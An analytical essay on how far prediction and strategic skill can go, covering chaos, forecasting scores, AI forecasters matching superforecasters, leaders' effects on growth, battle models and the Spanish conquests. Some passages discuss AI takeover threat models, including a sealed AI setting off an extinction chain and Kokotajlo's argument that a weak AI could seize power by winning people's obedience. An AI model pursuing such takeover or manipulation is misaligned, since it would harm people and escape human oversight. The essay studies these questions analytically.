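With errors that double every 1.5 days and a correction every day, *g* is about 1.6. An agent that can reduce the error to 0.1 each time keeps it below 0.16 for as long as it keeps correcting. Without corrections, the same error would double ten times in 15 days, growing about a thousandfold. The agent therefore needs to forecast only one day ahead, even to stay in control for years.

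*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) says that controlling a chaotic system requires countering the same kinds of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, before the errors grow too large. It describes the weather as partly controllable in this way, for example by seeding clouds and adjusting the effort daily. Complete control of a brain would require more than one correction a second, some of them microscopically precise and inside the brain, which AI Impacts considers impossible. Control also requires physical means that skill doesn't supply. Someone who knew exactly how to divert a hurricane would still need the aircraft or machinery to do it.

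Chaos sometimes reduces the effort needed to control a system, because a small push can have a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA used small amounts of fuel and several passes of the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it hadn't been built to visit. The engineers could do this because they understood the orbits and could track the spacecraft and correct its course on the way.

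Expert pinball players mostly avoid the chaos. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A reader commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to escape. A player who avoids the chaos can far outscore a beginner without predicting 12 bounces.

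An agent can also choose something that works whatever happens. Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding, with a 30% chance of rain that would cost them $10,000. A tent costs $2,000, and they have to book it months ahead. Without the tent, their expected loss is $3,000, so they should book it. With a perfect forecast, they would pay for the tent only if rain was coming, which would reduce their expected cost to $600 and save them $1,400 on average. If the tent cost $500, the forecast would save them $350, so foresight is worth less when precautions are cheap.

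### Does the limit matter in practice?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty builds up until more computing power no longer helps, which fundamentally limits intelligent decisions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes this argument and agrees that prediction has real limits, but concludes that they "do not seem to pose much of a meaningful upper bound" on what AI could do. Sotala reasons that the existence of a limit doesn't show that people are close to it. Some people forecast world events much better than others, and practice improves performance most in fields that are predictable and give quick, clear feedback. Even in poker, where luck can decide any one hand, the best move reliably raises the chance of winning.

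This evidence compares people with one another, so it can't show how much better than the best of them an agent could be. But Sotala's conclusion fits the fields where skill has brought the largest gains. Finding a flaw in a program or proving a theorem doesn't require predicting a chaotic system. Gas flows chaotically through a turbine, but the turbine's designer mainly needs to know average forces and temperatures. AI Impacts also doubts that chaos would make people equal to a far more intelligent agent, because many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable.

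Sotala's conclusion fails for plans that can't be corrected once they are under way. AI Impacts considers a story in which an AI system confined to a sealed computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events ending in human extinction. No agent could plan that chain, because its outcome would depend on details too small to know. If the system had continuing access to the outside world, it could watch each step and adjust, so it wouldn't need to foresee the whole chain.

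The limit matters when the last chance to change a decision comes before a useful forecast is possible. A farmer who sows in March for an August harvest has to choose the crop based on averages, and five more days of reliable forecasts wouldn't help with that choice. They could help a great deal in August, when the farmer decides which week to harvest.

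## Are the best forecasters of world events near the limit?

Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics, so the best evidence about how predictable elections and wars are comes from the scored forecasts of people and, now, AI systems. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events, do much better than the general public. People disagree about how much more accurate than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

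In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that machines won at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend on fast calculation. They think much of the error in forecasting is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

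They held AI to a demanding standard, since the trained humans they had in mind work in teams and may use simple automated tools. They also admitted the prediction is imprecise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for small human faults such as overconfidence.

In an interview with the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan gave two reasons why AI may do little better than professionals at most tasks. One is missing knowledge. Doctors would not cure many more patients by thinking faster, because medical research has not discovered enough about the body. The other is that people may already perform about as well as possible. Both could apply to forecasting, since outsiders don't know what a government is planning, and the government may not have decided yet.

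### What a Brier score can and can't show

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared error of their probability forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the probability that a perfect reasoner would give with the same information. The expected score is then

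*(p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

Better reasoning can remove the first term but not the second. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election and a forecaster says 90%. The expected score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. A perfect reasoner would say 70% and expect to score 0.21.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that mathematics problems have no irreducible part, so a perfect system would give every answer with complete confidence. In forecasting, the irreducible part could be most of the score. Nobody can observe *q*, so a forecaster's score doesn't show how much of it better reasoning could remove.

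A forecaster's record does show one kind of removable error. If the events a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, the forecaster is badly calibrated and can improve by being less confident. But good calibration doesn't prove that someone is near the limit. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. Their Brier score would be about 0.22, and if weather forecasting didn't exist, all of that error might look irreducible.

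More information can also lower the irreducible part. Suppose a private poll would change the candidate's 70% chance to 90% half the time and to 50% the other half. The irreducible part would fall from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. A mediocre forecaster who paid for the poll might then beat a perfect reasoner without it.

### Machines draw level

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 could not significantly outperform a forecaster who always said 50%, according to research reviewed in *Foresight Arena* (2026). ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with people's. In early results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) and the public about 0.121. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

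Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would often produce a gap at least as large as the one observed (p = 0.41).

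The significance of these results depends partly on the kind of question. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. That is less surprising, because looking up a lot of data helps with these questions. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

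The comparison's main weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explains that the newest models and the original superforecasters had answered none of the same questions. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

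Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises two more objections in *Not So Fast*. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data, and clients bring the company harder problems. Models may also be copying the market, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

The company has a stake in the answer, but *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, supports the second objection. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Some scored better than the price, but about 26 would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price. A system can therefore do very well on these questions without adding any information to the market price.

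### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In the newest results, from 1 December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so this is effectively a tie. The table adds the earlier seasons, with intervals from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*:

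| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval was calculated from the p-value. Metaculus bases the points on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. When the professionals led by 20 points, they typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did, such as 73% instead of 60%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 60.2% instead of 60%.

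Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Bots also rank near the top of the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. But rank in the Cup depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, running on a Claude model, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup but only 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

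Alexander (2026) wrote in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

### Why a tie fits both views

Parity between AI and the best human forecasters doesn't show that people are near the ceiling, because we would also expect to see it around now if AI were on its way far past them. The early superforecaster score was 0.096, and the best models' scores improved by about 0.015 over the year to October 2025. At that rate, a model starting from the superforecaster score would reach the limit within five months if the lowest possible score is 0.09, but could keep improving for three years if it is 0.05.

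The latest season adds little evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that bots gain about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. If those points are comparable with the ones in the table, the bots should have gained about three points between spring and summer. They gained one, but this figure is so uncertain that the real change could have been anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about eight.

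AI forecasters could plateau at the human level even if people were far from the limit of what can be predicted. A system that mostly copies market prices, which people set, would stop improving once it matched them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that predictability in social systems has a limit but says nobody yet knows where it is.

### What sports and films show

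One way to look for the ceiling is to see how much a sophisticated method gains over a crude one. Goel and colleagues did this with more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their crude model for football gives the home team a chance of

*0.58 + (H − A)/2*

where 0.58 is how often home teams win, *H* is the share of its last 16 games that the home team won, and *A* is the same for the visitors. If the home team won 12 of 16 and the visitors 8, its chance is about 71%. The model ignores injuries, tactics and everything else about the game.

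The researchers compared such models with betting markets, and with a baseline that knew only the historical average. The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean squared error):

| Prediction | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

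The markets beat the simple models by 3% for football and 6% for films. Adjusting the football market's forecasts for which teams were playing did not improve them. The researchers concluded that returns to information diminish very steeply and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, another essay by Alexander, objects that sports leagues keep games unpredictable on purpose. They use salary caps and player drafts to make teams more equal, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. In such a field, even a large advance in forecasting looks small. Knowing which teams were playing and how often they had won reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market's additional information reduced it by another 0.4, half as much.

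Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by repeating the test using only games between a team that usually won and one that usually lost. The simple model's error was 13.5 points, while the two markets they studied had errors of 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' advantage stayed small even when the teams were unequal.

The films are more revealing, because nobody sets out to make a film's revenue unpredictable. The simple model used only the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches. Since the errors are logarithms, 0.69 means the model was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.0, and the market by a factor of about 1.9. Perhaps no one could have done better, or no one in 2010 knew how to learn more from scripts, trailers and early reviews. The study compared two existing methods, which could be similarly accurate even if much better forecasts were possible.

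Alexander's other argument is that geopolitics has already proved more predictable than football. On Metaculus, professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by 0.04. But this gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. If half the questions were like whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, with a chance of 1%, and the other half were coin tosses, a perfect reasoner would beat the constant forecast by 0.12 points, almost as much as the professionals did, despite being unable to predict the coin tosses. The larger gap shows that the football figures don't apply to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that anyone could improve on the professionals.

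Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, still expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. In July 2026, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compared most predictions that people care about to forecasting next month's weather, though this is only an analogy.

### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%, and tries to estimate how far that might be. The essay uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. It considers three "anchors", each assuming that the advance from the best people to the best possible AI will be about as large as some other advance. For each anchor, Alexander imagines a market priced at 50% on an event that will happen, and asks what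 chance the AI would give it on average.

| Assumed size of the advance | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a market, in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best possible play | 85 | 62% |

These forecasts can be converted into Brier scores. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event the probability *q*, it gives the true outcome an average probability of *q*² + (1 − *q*)², or 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*), and its expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*). So an average forecast of *A* for the true outcome corresponds to a score of (1 − *A*)/2. The three anchors imply scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. Even under the most optimistic anchor, about three-quarters of the market's error on such a question would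 be irreducible.

People also disagree about how much such an improvement is worth. Alexander would be excited by a gain of 4 to 12 percentage points, because people often know roughly how likely something is and turn to a market to learn whether it is nearer 55% or 75%. A much better forecaster might also notice dangers nobody thought to ask about, such as a pandemic. Goel and colleagues doubt that a few percentage points matter much in politics or business, where important decisions are rare and subject to many other sources of error.

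The figures rest on very rough conversions. Alexander calls some of the scale's reference points guesses, says the arithmetic relied increasingly on AI, and notes that the scale is logarithmic, so equal distances on it don't represent equal progress.

The 65 in the table depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. The team puts it at about 50, but a reviewer told Alexander that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 50 is 15 points above the professionals', and adding another 15 gives 65. If the score is 40, the lead is only 5 points and the same calculation gives 45, which is within the range Alexander assigns to existing prediction markets.

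The chess anchor is even more fragile. It assumes that the best possible play is three pawns better than the best people, treats that as three times the gap between the champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Adding three times that gap to Samotsvety's score gives 95 if the team is at 50 and 55 if it is at 40. On Alexander's conversion, those scores give a range from about 54% to about 65%. The published score of 85 falls between 55 and 95. The three-pawn figure is also uncertain, since the handicap needed to even out a chess match depends on how long the players have to think.

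None of the anchors is based on evidence about what a perfect forecaster could know. Alexander offers them to show what a modest advance would look like, and they are useful for that, but they can't establish whether the advance is possible.

### From $35 to $2 million

A start-up founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A small forecasting advantage would be enough to produce such a gain, so it doesn't show that the AI's forecasting is far beyond human ability.

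Suppose a bot bets only at even odds and wins 54% of the time, the advantage in Alexander's first anchor. Its money grows fastest if it stakes 8% of it each time, which gives growth of about 0.32% per bet. Suppose also that it can't bet more than $5,000 without moving the price. It would need about 2,300 bets to turn $35 into $62,500, when an 8% stake reaches the $5,000 limit. After that it would earn an average of $400 per bet and need about 4,800 more bets to reach $2 million. That makes about 7,200 bets in total, or 240 a week for seven months. Alexander says that AI forecasters can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

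Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply the money by the same factor again, and the answer was no. The AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. In the example, earning the same dollar amount over another seven months would add about $2.9 million, even if every opportunity were still there. Multiplying the money by the same factor again would take it past $100 billion.

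The opportunities don't last, because a trader who buys an underpriced contract pushes its price up towards the right level. Goel and colleagues describe the general argument that if any method outperforms the market, someone can profit from it until the market price is just as accurate. A forecaster's profit therefore depends on being better than the other traders, and the potential profit shrinks as they improve, however much irreducible uncertainty there is.

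This also explains how bots can make so much money while forecasting only as well as the best people. Good human forecasters beat the markets too, but they may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract. A bot can do this all day for hundreds of contracts. Its profits are good evidence of speed and thoroughness, but weaker evidence that its judgement is better than a superforecaster's.

Cheap forecasts can also add to an agent's power even if they are no more accurate than expensive ones. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, in five minutes and for $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

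### Distant events and the effects of decisions

Preseen's system gave the same question about colds an 8.8% chance, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. These forecasts may all be right, or they may all reflect the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040. Forecasters learn by seeing which of their predictions came true, which takes too long for distant events. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

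Alexander suggests that some distant events may have very little irreducible uncertainty. Barring accidents such as an asteroid strike, someone who fully understood AI and economics might already know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on laws, wars and elections over the next quarter-century. If those are hard to predict, understanding the technology perfectly would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

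People making decisions usually want to know what would happen if they chose one policy or another. The usual way to ask is with a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute was still preparing its own benchmark for such questions.

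Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the time of the election, and that the winner has no effect on it afterwards:

| | Economy bad at the election | Economy good at the election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy a year later | 60% | 20% |

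A bad economy then follows 47% of opposition victories and 30% of opposition defeats. Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet voting for the opposition does not harm the economy. The rates differ because voters are more likely to choose the opposition when the economy is already bad.

Making separate forecasts for good and bad starting economies solves the problem in this example, but real elections involve many such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still fail if an important factor were missing from the list.

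Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Replaying from the same point many times also lets them measure *q*. If a player wins 700 of 1,000 continuations, *q* is about 0.7, and a forecaster who gave that player a 0.9 chance of winning has a removable error of 0.04 on top of the irreducible 0.21. Researchers can therefore measure directly how close the best forecasters are to the limit in the game, though the result may not carry over to real politics.

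### Forecasting AI itself

The clearest evidence that good forecasters can miss something comes from AI progress. In early summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each, that year. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. When an event happens, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a 50% forecast gets 0.25, where lower is better.

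One bad result doesn't prove much, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest that much of the error was avoidable. He also writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many people who work on AI safety, have predicted the field's progress better than superforecasters have. Alexander belongs to the AI safety community and may remember its successes best. If the comparison is right, superforecasters were some way below the limit on this subject, since other people did better at the time. Some experts dispute that AI forecasts have a special problem.

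Predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters have varied widely. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. AI reached parity on ForecastBench about nine months after that report. A simple extrapolation of the benchmark's trend had put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

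### What would settle the dispute

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Calling the forecasting prediction "now-falsified" is premature, because matching trained people is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them.

To refute the prediction, AI systems would have to beat a team of trained people with simple tools on the same new questions, by a clear margin and in several seasons. Many of the questions should concern unusual political events for which neither side can look up a market price. If scores are as noisy as in the last two Metaculus seasons, a lead in a single season would have to exceed about four to six points to be distinguishable from luck. If bots gain 0.9 points a month, they should be about 11 points ahead a year after drawing level, well above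 that threshold.

Researchers could also make the allowance for human faults that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, by correcting the human forecasts for overconfidence and comparing again. If the AI's lead disappeared, it would have come from poor human calibration. If the lead remained, the AI would be better than trained people at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor say won't happen.

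The opposite result, a plateau, would take longer to establish. The evidence would be convincing if forecasting scores stayed level for a couple of years while the same models kept improving at other things, and if systems of very different designs all stopped at about the same point. Alexander, writing in July 2026, expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

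Alexander and Reeves disagree about what a plateau in forecasting would mean for other skills. Alexander calls forecasting a great test case, because if AI stops at the human level there, that might be a sign that it will also do so in research and persuasion. Reeves thinks a plateau would be evidence of almost nothing about those skills, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A machine's failure to beat people at Candy Land is not evidence about its ability to do mathematics. Reeves has the stronger argument, because the uncertainty that limits an election forecast comes from the election itself, and a proof has no such uncertainty.

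## How much does strategic skill decide in politics, business and war?

Strategy means choosing actions against opponents who adapt, usually through an institution whose members may not cooperate. A forecaster only has to estimate a party's chance of winning the next election, say 60%. The party's leader has to pick a date, decide what to promise and choose which opponent to attack. Rival parties will respond to each choice, and the plan can fail because ministers leak it or local branches refuse to campaign for it. A limit on forecasting therefore doesn't translate directly into a limit on strategy. A leader can predict the result no better than pollsters do and still change it, although rivals are trying to change it too.

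### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI will gain little from being a better strategist. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do, but they expect its advantage to lie in work that can be judged early, such as a bridge design, which engineers can test before anyone builds the bridge. They expect little advantage in setting a company's ten-year strategy, because nobody can be confident about the strategy until the company has followed it.

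Their main reason is that uncertainty builds up as a plan gets longer. Suppose a plan works only if the planner foresees an opponent's response correctly at every step, and that the best possible planner is right 70% of the time and a competent human 60%:

| Steps in the plan | Best possible planner | Competent human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
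| 5 | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| 10 | 3% | 0.6% | 2 points |

In this invented example, the better planner's lead is largest for fairly short plans, and neither planner should attempt a ten-step plan. Barak and Edelman likewise expect AI's "sweet spot" to be at a planning horizon that is not too long.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can explain a proposal in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive with superhuman foresight might have no such explanation. Its strategy would resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after examining thousands of replies, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they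 expect the firm with the human chief executive to keep up. They draw the same conclusion about an AI that tried to take control of the world, since it would face people with powerful AI tools.

They also doubt that developers can easily train such a strategist. A system that gets its reward only at the end of a long task learns little from failed attempts, and the share of attempts that succeed shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A company can't return to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can. Progress since the essay, which dates from the time of GPT-3, partly supports this, since METR's longest time horizons, of more than a day, are for tasks with checkable answers.

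One reader objected, correctly, that an AI needs only one long plan that works, but the AI would also have to recognise that plan in advance among many that look equally good. Another reader denied that scientists pursue short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many executives look no further than the next quarter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 also supports this objection, because it took months of work. A computer could check every step, so quick feedback may matter more than short-term goals.

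### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the military test scores of Swedish men in various occupations. The scores run from 1 to 9.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
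| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies score lower than doctors on cognitive tests but earn three times as much. Some argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

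Like the Swedish wage data, these averages show who gets the jobs but don't measure how much ability helps people do them. Medical schools select students by exam results, while voters and boards look for other things. Even if people in the top 0.1% were 20 times as likely as anyone else to run a large company, they would hold only 2% of those jobs. The scores also rise with company size, as one would expect if ability helped.

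Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if that improved results. This assumes that boards can tell who will succeed. But Barak and Edelman also say that evaluations of chief executives tend to be controversial, and note that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT.

### What happens when a leader dies

Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth under a new leader is weak evidence that the leader caused it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the economy had no influence on when they died. If leaders made no difference, growth in the five years after a death would differ from growth in the five years before it only by the usual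 random amount.

The study measures this with a ratio *J*, the observed variation in these changes divided by the variation that chance would produce. A ratio of 1 would suggest that leaders don't matter. If a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds

*σ × √((J − 1) / T)*

to annual growth. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five years on each side. The ratio was 1.312, which gives about 1.5 points a year. Ten years of that would make a country about 16% richer.

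For autocrats the ratio was 1.621, which gives 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Either institutions there prevent one person from changing growth much, or successive leaders are too alike for the test to detect a difference. The deaths had no visible effect on wars, but wars are too rare for a sample of 57 deaths to rule one out.

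So one person who already has enough power can matter a great deal. The study can't show how much of the difference came from skill, because "quality" here includes a leader's aims. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution for political reasons, and a more skilful strategist with the same aims might have harmed growth just as much.

Good leaders are also hard to identify. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant, because growth also varies randomly. Growth that varies by 6 points a year still varies by about 1.9 points when averaged over ten years, more than the 1.5 points that a good leader adds. The leader's effect would be twice the size of the noise only after about 64 years of that leader's results. An AI learning statecraft from such results would face the same problem.

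### Chief executives and generals

Economists have tried similar comparisons in business. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between large American companies, and found that investment, debt and profitability tended to change with the executive. But boards don't hire at random, and a company that has already decided to expand may look for an executive known for expanding. When Edward Fee and colleagues examined departures the companies had not chosen, such as those caused by death or illness, they found that company policies changed no more than usual.

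Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive in America with the most talented would raise the company's value by only 0.016%. For a company worth $500 billion, that is $80 million, so even a tiny difference in skill could justify a large difference in pay. Their model assumes that the most talented people already run the largest companies. The estimate also compares only people near the top, so it doesn't show how much someone far better would add.

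Generals face an opponent more directly. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of a battle in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. The side with the larger value of

*effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²*

wins. An army outnumbered three to one would therefore need soldiers nine times as effective.

A good general can get round this by choosing whom to fight. Suppose 100 soldiers face 140 who are equally effective. In a single battle the 100 lose, and the 140 have about 98 left. But if the general catches the enemy in two separate groups of 70, the 100 win the first battle with

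*√(100² − 70²) ≈ 71*

soldiers left, who then narrowly beat the other 70. The victory requires an enemy careless enough to divide, so the same skill would gain much less against an equally good general.

Measuring generals' skill in real wars is much harder. In 2017 Ethan Arsht used Wikipedia's data on several thousand battles to estimate how many more victories each general had won than a replacement would have with the same number of troops. Napoleon came out far ahead, with more than 16 extra wins in 43 battles, and Robert E. Lee came out below average. The method adjusts only for troop numbers, so generals also get credit for advantages such as better guns and training. Generals also choose when to fight, and they get no credit for avoiding a hopeless battle. Winning battles doesn't guarantee winning the war either, as Napoleon found in Russia.

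After allowing for terrain, weapons and defensive positions, the American officer Trevor Dupuy estimated that German ground troops in the Second World War were about 20% more effective than the British and American troops they fought. That figure describes whole armies rather than their commanders, and critics objected that Dupuy had adjusted his formula to fit past battles.

### Cortés and Pizarro

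Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses these conquests to dispute the idea that an AI with few resources would need godlike technology to take over the world. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords, and their guns took two minutes to reload. Many exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

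Kokotajlo argues that conquest largely consists of persuading people to obey. Conquerors don't need to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies who help with the next. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, which would mean about 45,000 allies if about 900 Spaniards took part in the final siege. Kokotajlo thinks experience helped the Spaniards win obedience, since they had met many more unfamiliar peoples than the Incas had. Pizarro could also copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

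Critics give strategy less credit for the same events. Some think steel armour made the Spaniards nearly immune to Aztec weapons, although Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards died in battle and that they were nearly wiped out several times. Others point out that the peoples the Aztecs threatened or ruled were looking for allies too, and saw the Spaniards as a useful addition to an existing war.

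The most serious objection concerns disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death led to a civil war between two of his sons. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected to conclude that disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war. Skilled commanders can exploit a civil war, but the Spaniards didn't plan the epidemic that caused this one. Disease didn't help the Portuguese capture ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, Kokotajlo's third example, but they had a large advantage in ships and naval guns.

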